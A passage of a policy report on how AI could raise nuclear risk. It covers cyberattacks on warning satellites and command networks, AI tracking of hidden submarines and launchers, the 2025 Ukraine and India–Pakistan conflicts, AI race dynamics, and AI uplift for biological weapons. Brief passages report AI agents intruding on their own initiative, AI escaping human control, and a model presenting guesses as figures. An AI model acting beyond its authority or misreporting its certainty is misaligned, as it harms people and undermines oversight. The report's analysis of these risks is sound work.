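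Beijing would have had good reasons to doubt the denial. Governments routinely deny spying, and an agent acting on its own may leave the same traces as one acting on orders. A government that did order an attack could also blame a runaway AI. But a company's detailed public admission might be more convincing than an official denial, because it embarrasses the company and outsiders can check parts of it.

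The Federation of American Scientists points out that deterrence and crisis communication depend on actors that others can identify, reassure and hold accountable. It is discussing far more powerful AI systems that have escaped human control, but a milder form of the problem already exists. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have caused a military crisis, but they are weak evidence of how a rival would react. Australia is an American ally, and Hugging Face was an American-based company with no role in nuclear warning.

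### Warning and communication satellites

Besides the infrared satellites that detect missile launches, nuclear forces rely on communication satellites to carry data and orders. According to Acton, the most important dual-use ones are generally in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator, or in long elliptical orbits. Satellites in both kinds of orbit travel far from Earth, which once made them hard to attack. Acton wrote in 2019 that Russia and China were developing weapons that could reach them and that the United States might follow.

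A missile-warning satellite can become a target in a conventional war even if its owner changes nothing. Ground radars built for ballistic missiles can hardly detect hypersonic gliders, which fly lower, so satellites are probably the best existing way to detect a glider launch. If the United States deploys gliders with conventional warheads, Russian and possibly Chinese warning satellites will also help defend against conventional attacks. American commanders would then have a reason to attack satellites that also warn of nuclear attack.

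Losing early-warning satellites would matter most to a state that plans to launch before enemy warheads land, as China may be preparing to do. Acton thinks attacks on China's warning satellites could make its leaders fear losing their nuclear forces unless they used them. A state that intends to absorb an attack and retaliate later needs immediate warning less, but it still has to communicate with its forces.

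Interference could also prevent leaders from discovering that an alarm is false. In the earlier invented example, leaders who already expected an attack were 91% sure that an alarm was real, and a second sensor that detected nothing cut this to 9%. If jamming has disabled the second sensor, they remain 91% sure. They may become even more certain, since an enemy planning a nuclear strike would also want to disable the sensor.

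Jamming, which drowns out a signal, is easier than hacking in some respects. Schneider notes that satellite links are often relatively fixed, so they are easier to target electronically than links between moving aircraft. She worries most about attacks that alter data without disabling anything. Operators who discover that some of their data is false may stop trusting all of it, including correct warnings, and that distrust could spread well beyond one program.

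AI could help both attackers and defenders. AISI's simulated company networks provide little evidence about jamming or anti-satellite weapons, but skilled agents might attack the ground computers that satellites depend on. The Federation of American Scientists adds that military AI needs reliable power and communications, so a cyberattack on an electricity grid could indirectly weaken surveillance. Defenders can use AI to combine data from many sensors, discard readings that do not fit, and preserve a usable picture when some satellites are out of action. But combining the data also concentrates it in a few large processing centres that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Schneider considers these centres more dangerous targets than the sensors.

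### Isolation, defence and past restraint

No AI agent is publicly known to have reached any state's nuclear command system (NC3). A government that found one might well keep it secret, but the lack of known cases is consistent with specialists' view that these systems are hard to reach. Lindsay writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulties of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". Schneider considers command centres the hardest cyber targets, and land cables the most secure means of communication because an attacker needs physical access to them. AISI's models, by contrast, started with a connection to the network they were attacking.

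Isolation offers less reassurance about the rest of the chain, because warning data has to travel from sensors to leaders, often over equipment that conventional forces use too. Lindsay also warns that attempted intrusions into NC3 could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis, so an intrusion that fails to gain control could still do harm. Old technology will protect American systems less as it is retired. Schneider and colleagues report that in 2017 the United States began a modernisation effort with over $77 billion to replace analogue systems with digital ones.

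Whether NC3 has enough redundancy, or spare capacity, depends on the part in question. Acton argues that cost-cutting reduced redundancy in the American system, while Schneider thinks that digital sensors have made warning networks much more resilient. Both can be right, because a state may have many sensors and still depend on a few processing centres, command posts or communication links.

AI that can find a weakness for an attacker can also find it for the owner, which should favour defenders who repair it quickly. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stresses that the AISI result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the simulated network may be more secure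 than many real ones, and he urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. That could be difficult for a nuclear command system, where engineers must test every change carefully because a faulty repair could itself disrupt early warning of an attack.

The best reason to doubt that cyberattacks lead to nuclear war is the historical record. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber operations, conventional wars, war games and survey experiments, and finds little sign that cyberattacks make crises more violent. Some studies suggest that cyberattacks can calm a crisis by giving leaders a less violent way to respond. Nuclear-armed states already target one another constantly in cyberspace, according to the U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence*, but they have not settled which cyberattacks would justify a military response. When reporters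 linked China to recent breaches of American agencies, President Trump played down the breaches, saying that the two countries spy on each other.

This record mostly concerns espionage and limited sabotage outside a direct war between nuclear-armed states. It is good evidence that such governments can tolerate many intrusions in peacetime, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if they were already fighting, had lost a warning satellite, and then found an intruder in the network that carries their launch orders.

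## How could AI change a conventional war between nuclear-armed states?

AI could help one side find the other's hidden nuclear weapons, help cheap conventional weapons destroy them, and spread false information that makes the war harder to control. Two conflicts in 2025 provide some evidence. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May, and Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked Russian bomber bases with drones in June.

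### What a disarming attack would require

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast three ways a rival might take away a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack: destroying its whole arsenal at once, disabling its command networks, or building missile defences that stop any surviving missiles.

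AI could help missile defences predict trajectories and tell warheads from decoys. However, decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, and a state can disguise its missile tests to mislead a rival's software. Most of the debate is therefore about finding and destroying a rival's weapons before launch.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* treats the threat as more serious than Winter-Levy and Lalwani do, but the requirements it lists are daunting. An attacker must simultaneously prevent a launch on warning, destroy every submarine within minutes and find all the mobile launchers.

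In an invented example, a state has 4 missile submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers. An attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent. Even so, its chance of destroying all of them is only about 49% (0.95⁴ × 0.99⁵⁰). A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

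If one AI system tracked all the targets of a disarming strike, the outcomes would probably be correlated, so the strike could be more likely to succeed everywhere or to fail against many targets at once. The attacker could not test the strike on the rival's real forces to find out which.

### Finding missiles on trucks

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. Crews hide the trucks under netting or bridges and in tunnels, and can move them at night or under cloud. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to searching for them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives engineers pictures for training software.

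The software would not have to pinpoint a launcher. In most unclassified models, the attacker fires nuclear warheads at the whole area where the launcher could be. That area depends on how far the launcher can drive between the last sighting and the arrival of the warheads:

area = π × (speed × time)²

A launcher that travels at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres an hour after it was last seen. If faster analysis cuts that time to 20 minutes, the area falls to about 1,260 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. A conventional warhead destroys a much smaller area, so a purely conventional attack would need almost continuous tracking.

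By the same formula, a defender can make a launcher harder to find by driving it faster, since doubling its speed quadruples the area it could be in. Lalwani also mentions covering roads with netting, building decoy vehicles and, during a war, attacking the satellites used in the search. Most of these measures are simple, so a state can protect its launchers without AI as good as its rival's.

### Finding submarines

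Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Modern nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. An optimist about AI would expect it to help find them by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, satellite radar that might pick up faint wakes, and underwater drones that patrol continuously.

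The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were "likely to evaporate" over the next 30 years. But Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, considers a threat to these submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Of the technologies in this debate, he found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, could improve detection, and that the improvement was incremental.

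Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that an algorithm that detects fainter signals also produces more false alarms, so software can't fully compensate for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean. The range of passive sonar appears to be shrinking. Climate change may be contributing, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is reducing acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

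Geography matters as much as software in finding submarines. American missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they generally stay in defended waters near home, called bastions. A navy can install and repair sensors in its own bastion far more easily than off an enemy's coast, so Stefanick expects new sensors to protect missile submarines more than they threaten them.

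China's "Transparent Ocean" programme is a planned network that would run from seabed sensors to satellites and use AI to combine the data. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, describes it in *China's Undersea Strategy* (2026), testimony to a US congressional commission. He says the system is still in development and calls AI-enabled transparency of the oceans unlikely. But if even part of the network works near China's coast, it could make those waters more dangerous for American submarines and safer for China's own missile submarines.

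Submarines may not always be hard to find. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says this never came close to allowing a disarming strike, but it shows that a state can be slow to adapt. He also allows that a very rapid jump in AI could produce tracking methods nobody has thought of, which arguments based on known sensors can't rule out.

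### Submarine warfare near a nuclear force

A conventional war could threaten missile submarines even if they remain hard to detect. American attack submarines hunting Chinese warships in the South China Sea would operate where China also keeps missile submarines. An American crew might sink one while looking for other targets, or China might conclude from the hunt that the United States was trying to eliminate its nuclear force.

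In 1986 the United States openly planned to threaten Soviet missile submarines throughout a war. Stefanick notes that the country no longer emphasises such plans in public, and that it had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Better sonar software could make each submarine more effective. One study he quotes suggests restricting operations against Chinese missile submarines to reduce the nuclear danger, but this would give up some conventional advantage.

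China is testing two designs of uncrewed vessel, each about 40 metres long, that could carry torpedoes, mines or only sensors. Horowitz thinks China benefits when its rivals don't know what such vessels carry or where they are. But that uncertainty could also lead a rival to mistake a surveillance vessel for a weapon aimed at its nuclear submarines, as in the scenario from Waslekar and colleagues.

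### Why fear can be enough

The arguments from physics mostly concern the attacker, who needs near-certainty. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president probably would not, which makes a deliberate disarming attack unattractive.

A defender needs much less evidence to fear a first strike than an attacker needs to launch one. A 5% chance of destroying the defender's whole nuclear force would be a hopeless gamble for the attacker, but the defender might still respond to that risk by putting its forces on alert or planning to launch on warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes this point and argues that even unjustified fears could make states quick to launch in a crisis.

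Su and colleagues give several examples of this fear:

- A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed that the United States build truck-mounted missiles because AI and new sensors might expose its submarines.
- Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers.
- A committee of the British House of Lords accepted in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike capability and make first use of nuclear weapons in a crisis more likely.

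These documents show that advisers take the possibility seriously, but they don't show that any government has changed its alert level because of AI. Pakistan may be closer to a real response. It has developed missiles that carry several warheads, partly to overcome Indian missile defences, and Pakistani analysts say those defences use AI.

Some responses to the exposure of nuclear forces are much safer than others. Hiding weapons better makes a state less vulnerable without threatening anyone, whereas planning to launch on warning leaves less time to find a mistake. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the technologies that might expose nuclear forces could also protect them, through deception, better warning and more robust communications.

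### The attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed that cheap conventional weapons can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled drones into Russia inside wooden cabins on trucks. The SBU said it launched 117 of them at four air bases. Satellite images showed wrecked bombers at Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and at Olenya in the Arctic.

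Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those. Even by the lower estimate, the loss was serious, because Russia no longer builds the older bomber types. The aircraft had been firing conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to attack them that had nothing to do with Russia's nuclear forces.

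AI seems to have played a limited part in the attack, and the smuggling was probably more important. According to the SBU, human operators controlled the drones remotely, and when some drones lost their signal, software took over along a planned route. Su and colleagues write more broadly that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged bombers, early-warning aircraft and early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025, citing only a Kyiv Post report that Ukraine had trained AI for the June attack at an aviation museum. Software may have helped drones recognise aircraft or aim at weak points, but there is no independent account of how many drones used it or whether the attack would have failed without it.

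Ukraine also did not need AI to find the bombers, because they were parked in the open at well-known bases, where commercial satellites could photograph them. Finding them was a very different task from tracking a submarine or a truck hidden under netting.

AI could play a larger role in future attacks of this kind. Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for the combination of AI, autonomy, new manufacturing methods and precision guidance that lets states field large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. A drone that recognises its own target does not need a radio link, so jamming is less effective against it. A few hundred such drones, hidden near a missile base, could perhaps attack launchers as they left their shelters.

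### How Russia responded

Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 in ways that seemed to cover this attack. The doctrine now treats aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one as a possible reason for nuclear use. It also requires an assessment of damage to critically important military infrastructure. Ukraine had American, British and French support and had just destroyed part of Russia's bomber force.

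Russia responded with conventional weapons. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the next day, as planned, and agreed to exchange prisoners. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump by telephone on 4 June that Russia would have to respond. On the night of 5 to 6 June, Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine in what its defence ministry called retaliation for Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia made no publicly known change to its nuclear alert level.

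Russia's restraint after Ukraine attacked its bombers is evidence against the idea that any attack on nuclear-capable forces leads automatically to nuclear escalation. But Russia had good reasons for restraint that might not apply elsewhere. The attack left intact its submarines and land-based missiles, which carry most of its deployed long-range warheads, and Ukraine could not follow it with a nuclear strike. If NATO had destroyed the same bombers during a war in the Baltic, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether NATO would attack their missile silos next.

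### Four days between India and Pakistan

The fighting in May 2025 followed an attack on tourists, and it moved from suspected militant camps to military air bases within three days.

- **22 April:** Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.
- **7 May:** India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it called terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted some losses.
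- **8 and 9 May:** Both sides sent drones across the border and exchanged artillery fire.
- **10 May:** India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and the two governments agreed to stop fighting that afternoon.

Like the Ukrainian attack, the attack on Nur Khan brought a conventional weapon close to part of a nuclear force. Su and colleagues write that India's BrahMos cruise missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source is a blog from a Pakistani institute. The missile's speed alone is enough to explain why Pakistan had less than a minute to judge what kind of warhead it carried.

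On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place or was planned. The announcement may have been a deliberate warning to India or the United States. Foreign officials had to interpret two authentic but contradictory statements from the same government.

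### False reports during the fighting

People on both sides shared a lot of false material. In one fabricated video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit losing two fighter aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Indian television channels wrongly reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. Clips from a video game and footage of older wars circulated as scenes from the fighting.

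Around the end of the fighting, social media users also spread a false story that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India denied attacking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that there had been no radiation release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. If the rumour had spread two days earlier, Pakistan might have had to deny it while Indian missiles were still landing.

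Only some of this material needed AI, since television presenters can repeat false rumours without it and old footage is free to reuse. The crisis is therefore better evidence that false information spreads quickly during a war than that AI makes the problem much worse.

There is also no public evidence that fabricated content changed a military decision. The main steps followed events that both governments could check, such as the killings near Pahalgam and the missile attacks on air bases. Because cabinet discussions are secret, any influence on leaders could remain hidden for years, but the known sequence of events can be explained without it.

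India and Pakistan disagree about how the fighting stopped. Trump announced the ceasefire and said the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two countries' directors of military operations had agreed to it directly by telephone. In both accounts, officials used channels that let them confirm who was speaking, which a fabricated video on social media could not easily interfere with.

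The effect on public opinion is harder to judge. People who believe their country is winning may press their leaders to reject a ceasefire and keep fighting. But exaggerated reports of success can also make a ceasefire easier by letting each government claim victory, as India and Pakistan both did in May 2025.

Kempkey and colleagues worry more about the long-term effect on crisis communication. If synthetic video and audio become common, officials may distrust authentic messages as well as false ones. They also count India and Pakistan among the current high-risk cases because opposing great powers now back them for the first time, so a misunderstanding could draw in more states. Their argument about the future is reasonable, but the 2025 fighting does not yet support it.

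### What AI persuasion could add

Language models can now persuade people very effectively. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is particularly useful because it measures what people did, not only what they said they believed.

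These findings don't transfer directly to a crisis between states. A potential donor has little reason to investigate the canvasser, while a head of government has intelligence services and advisers, and strongly suspects that the enemy is lying. Persuading a large public through conversation also requires time and people's attention, and the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted only four days. The experiments may be more relevant to the weeks before a war, when a government could use many automated accounts to build support for retaliation.

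Persuasive AI could also influence a crisis from inside a headquarters. An officer who uses a language model for decision support may ask it to justify its recommendation. If the model's arguments are more persuasive than those of the officer's colleagues, the group could miss mistakes that debate would normally expose. Nobody has tested this with real officials in a nuclear crisis, so it remains an inference from experiments with other people and on other topics.

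### How the mechanisms could meet

In a hypothetical war over Taiwan, American submarines are hunting Chinese warships when China loses contact with one of its missile submarines. The cause is a broken antenna, but Chinese analysts know that the United States recently installed better sonar software, and some suspect that the submarine has been sunk.

The next day, American drones attack an air base to stop conventional bombing raids. The base also houses a few nuclear-capable bombers. American commanders consider these bombers incidental to the attack, but Chinese leaders now see losses in two parts of their nuclear force. Then a fabricated recording appears online in which an American admiral seems to describe a plan to disarm China.

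The three events together suggest a pattern, though none would be convincing alone. Leaders who already expect an attack would find a false missile warning much more persuasive, and attacks on satellites or networks could remove the data that would show the warning is false. The recording matters mainly because it offers a single explanation for two losses that have unrelated causes.

The 2025 conflicts support parts of this story much better than others.

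| Link | Attack on Russian bombers | India–Pakistan fighting |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps find hidden nuclear forces | Not tested, because the bombers stood in the open | No public evidence |
| Conventional weapons damage or endanger nuclear forces | Yes, with about 10 aircraft destroyed on the American estimate | Partly, through the attack on Nur Khan |
| AI makes the attack more effective | Plausible, but mainly on Ukraine's word | Claimed in a Pakistani institute's blog |
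| The attack leads to a nuclear alert or threat | No public sign | Unclear, given the contradictory statements about the command meeting |
| False information changes leaders' decisions | No public sign | Much false material, but no known effect |

The evidence is strongest for the threat that conventional weapons pose to nuclear-related targets, but this threat also depends least on AI. Ukraine and India damaged or endangered such targets with weapons that would probably have worked without it. The consequences would be more serious if AI could expose hidden forces, but neither conflict tested whether it can.

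Two conflicts that ended without nuclear use provide little evidence of how large the danger is, and the same is true of the few Cold War crises. Neither conflict combined all the elements of the Taiwan example, in which the attacker has nuclear weapons and the victim is losing parts of the nuclear force it needs to retaliate.

### Could an AI race itself cause a war?

In these examples, states are already fighting over something other than AI. Some researchers think states could also go to war over AI itself. They are mostly concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people, and the far more capable superintelligence that might follow.

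A government might fear that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a lasting ability to dominate the others. It would then have a motive to attack before its rival finished. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider this kind of preventive war especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its advantage. Such a promise is hard to make credible because the state could break it once it became dominant.

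In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to disable rivals' AI projects, and they hope this threat will keep the peace. The possible actions escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, perhaps, physical strikes. They recommend that states make this escalation ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Fortified data centres would be harder to sabotage, which could weaken deterrence much as missile defences could weaken nuclear deterrence.

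Whether sabotaging a rival's AI programme reduces the risk of war depends on whether the sabotage works and whether the victim retaliates. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop a national AI programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the leading AI states, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Citing work by Burdette and Demelash at RAND and by Wildeford and Delaney, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless computing project. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see no reason to attack.

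An attack to prevent a rival from achieving dominance is hard to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that a government sees a 20% chance of its rival achieving dominance, and that an attack would halve this to 10% but carry a 10% chance of nuclear war. Because the attack would add as much risk as it removes, it makes sense only if domination would be worse than nuclear war. The case is weaker still if the rival can rebuild its data centres within a year or two.

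Rendall and colleagues nevertheless take the danger seriously. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes the problem worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would raise the value of an island over which the United States and China might already fight.

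The argument for preventive war also depends on whether hidden weapons would stay hidden. If China's submarines and mobile launchers could survive anything that American AI made possible, China would have less to fear from coming second in AI, and the same applies to the United States. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others think espionage would soon erase any lead. But a government that doubted these arguments would have to decide whether to go to war before its rival's system existed, when it could not test what the system could do.

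Governments can make an AI race more or less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one state races, its rivals become more likely to race too. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it to start.

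## How do biological and chemical threats connect with AI and nuclear risk?

Policy papers on convergence often merge two claims. The first is that AI makes attacks with biological and chemical weapons more likely or more harmful, and the second is that this danger worsens nuclear risk or is worsened by it. Researchers now have real but incomplete evidence about the first claim. The second rests mostly on argument, and the clearest case of a disease affecting nuclear risk, during the COVID-19 pandemic, did not involve AI.

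### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift is the extra capability that a person gains from AI compared with other available means. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public test of uplift in a physical laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, with no instructor, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless.

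Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main outcome. Chance easily explains the difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it.

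Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. This is partly because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. But a later analysis of the participants' conversations, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. The distinction matters for forecasting because newer models may well give better advice, but they can't improve anyone's manual dexterity.

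### Why the trial does not settle what newer models can do

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 19% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, but so few finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The conditions were also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, as a determined person could. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

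AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves, and experts can use them to try far more designs than before, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to run part of a laboratory workflow, in simulation and on harmless organisms. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) mentions an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not humans. These findings don't show how well a novice with a 2026 model would do in a real laboratory, and nobody appears to have published a trial that tests this.

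### What one developer concluded in September 2026

Developers test newer models mainly on questions and plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

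Anthropic treats the first threshold as reached and the second as not reached. Its confidence about the first varies within the document. The summary says the company judges the model to have the capability, while the detailed discussion says this is hard to establish and that the company assumes it out of caution. The second wording fits the evidence better:

- On a virology test that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for experts.
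- Biology experts who developed attack scenarios with the model gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time.
- In a harmless exercise on crop disease, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.
- The model presented guesses as figures and made overoptimistic plans. Users who knew the subject tended to catch the errors, and others carried them forward.

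The last finding resembles the pattern in the novice trial and suggests that the first people to gain much from AI may be those who already know some biology. These are a company's assessments of its own product, based partly on expert opinion, and the tests did not include laboratory work.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Specialists disagree about what these cases mean. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay in a newsletter that campaigns against risky virus research, quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who saw nothing in the cases that required AI but thought AI made such work possible for more people. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said nobody could determine whether the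 research was connected to a state weapons programme. Wain-Hobson objects that the critics overlook the users' attempts to hide their identities.

AI agents acting alone are a more distant concern. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials or released a pathogen on its own initiative.

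The public evidence on chemical weapons is thinner. The best-known example is from 2022, when researchers showed that drug-design software could propose 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* still cites this result, alongside scientists who think present safeguards are enough. The researchers did not make the substances, and a proposed molecule is not a weapon, so the Future of Life Institute overstates the result when it treats such work as proof that AI could generate thousands of new chemical weapons. Anthropic's newer tests are not much help either, because two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero.

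### Threats listed side by side

AI plausibly raises biological risk, and researchers have partly measured the effect, but many papers on convergence never connect it to nuclear risk. The Future of Life Institute criticises experts for examining technologies in isolation, but it discusses biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and nuclear weapons separately. It warns of cyberattacks on nuclear arsenals but does not explain how a biological attack could lead to a nuclear one.

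The Federation of American Scientists goes further in principle but has the same gap. It describes escalation from conventional to nuclear war, from cyberattacks to physical force, and through false information, but none of these paths starts with a disease. It discusses its biological and nuclear worst cases separately, and mentions only in general terms that a pandemic can strain political institutions and alter international relations.

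Four links could fill the gap, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

### An outbreak of unclear origin during a crisis

If people near a naval base fall ill with an unknown disease while two nuclear-armed states are close to war, the government faces the problem of attribution. It has to find out whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate and, if it is deliberate, who caused it.

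Such coincidences need not be rare. If a country had a hypothetical six puzzling outbreaks a year, the chance that at least one would begin during a 30-day crisis would be about 39%. An outbreak during a crisis is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though frightened leaders may see it as stronger evidence.

Attribution is slow and often disputed. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The letters' wording pointed to Islamist extremists, and some commentators suspected Iraq. It took the FBI until 2008 to blame Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. By then, Secretary of State Colin Powell had mentioned the letters at the UN Security Council while arguing that Iraq was hiding biological weapons, and the United States had invaded Iraq. The letters were at most a small part of the case for that war,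 but this is still the nearest thing to a real example of an unsolved biological attack contributing to a military decision.

Other cases are evidence against rapid escalation, because none is known to have led to a nuclear alert. The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak that had come from one of its military laboratories, and Russia admitted this only in 1992. American and Chinese officials traded accusations over the origin of COVID-19, which remains disputed. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

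One reason may be that a missile warning leaves leaders minutes to decide, while a disease spreads over days or weeks, so they need not act before investigators report. The danger would be greater if an outbreak hit the crews of missile submarines, or if it coincided with other ambiguous losses like those in the Taiwan example.

AI could make it harder or easier to trace a biological attack to its source. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group cited by Homeland Security Newswire, thinks AI could help someone design an agent that existing tracing methods would miss, but could also improve those methods. The commission considers the United States "still not fully ready" to determine who is responsible for the next attack. The Federation of American Scientists says surveillance systems may struggle to tell engineered outbreaks from natural ones, especially when data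 is scarce or manipulated. The argument that confusion over an outbreak's origin could lead to nuclear use is well made. History supports the claim that such confusion occurs, but nobody has shown that it leads to nuclear use.

### What nuclear doctrines leave open

Some governments have said officially that they might answer a biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons, and others have left room for it.

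| State | Official text | Position |
|---|---|---|
| India | Government statement, January 2003 | After a major biological or chemical attack, India "will retain the option of retaliating with nuclear weapons" |
| Russia | Nuclear deterrence doctrine, November 2024 | Reserves the right to answer nuclear or "other types of weapons of mass destruction" with nuclear weapons |
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Nuclear weapons must also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" |
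| United Kingdom | Integrated Review, 2021 | May reconsider its promise not to attack non-nuclear states because of chemical and biological threats or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" |
| China | Standing no-first-use policy | Will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances" |

India and Russia are the most explicit about nuclear retaliation. India makes it an exception to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The British text qualifies a promise and doesn't threaten retaliation, but it comes closest to mentioning something like AI.

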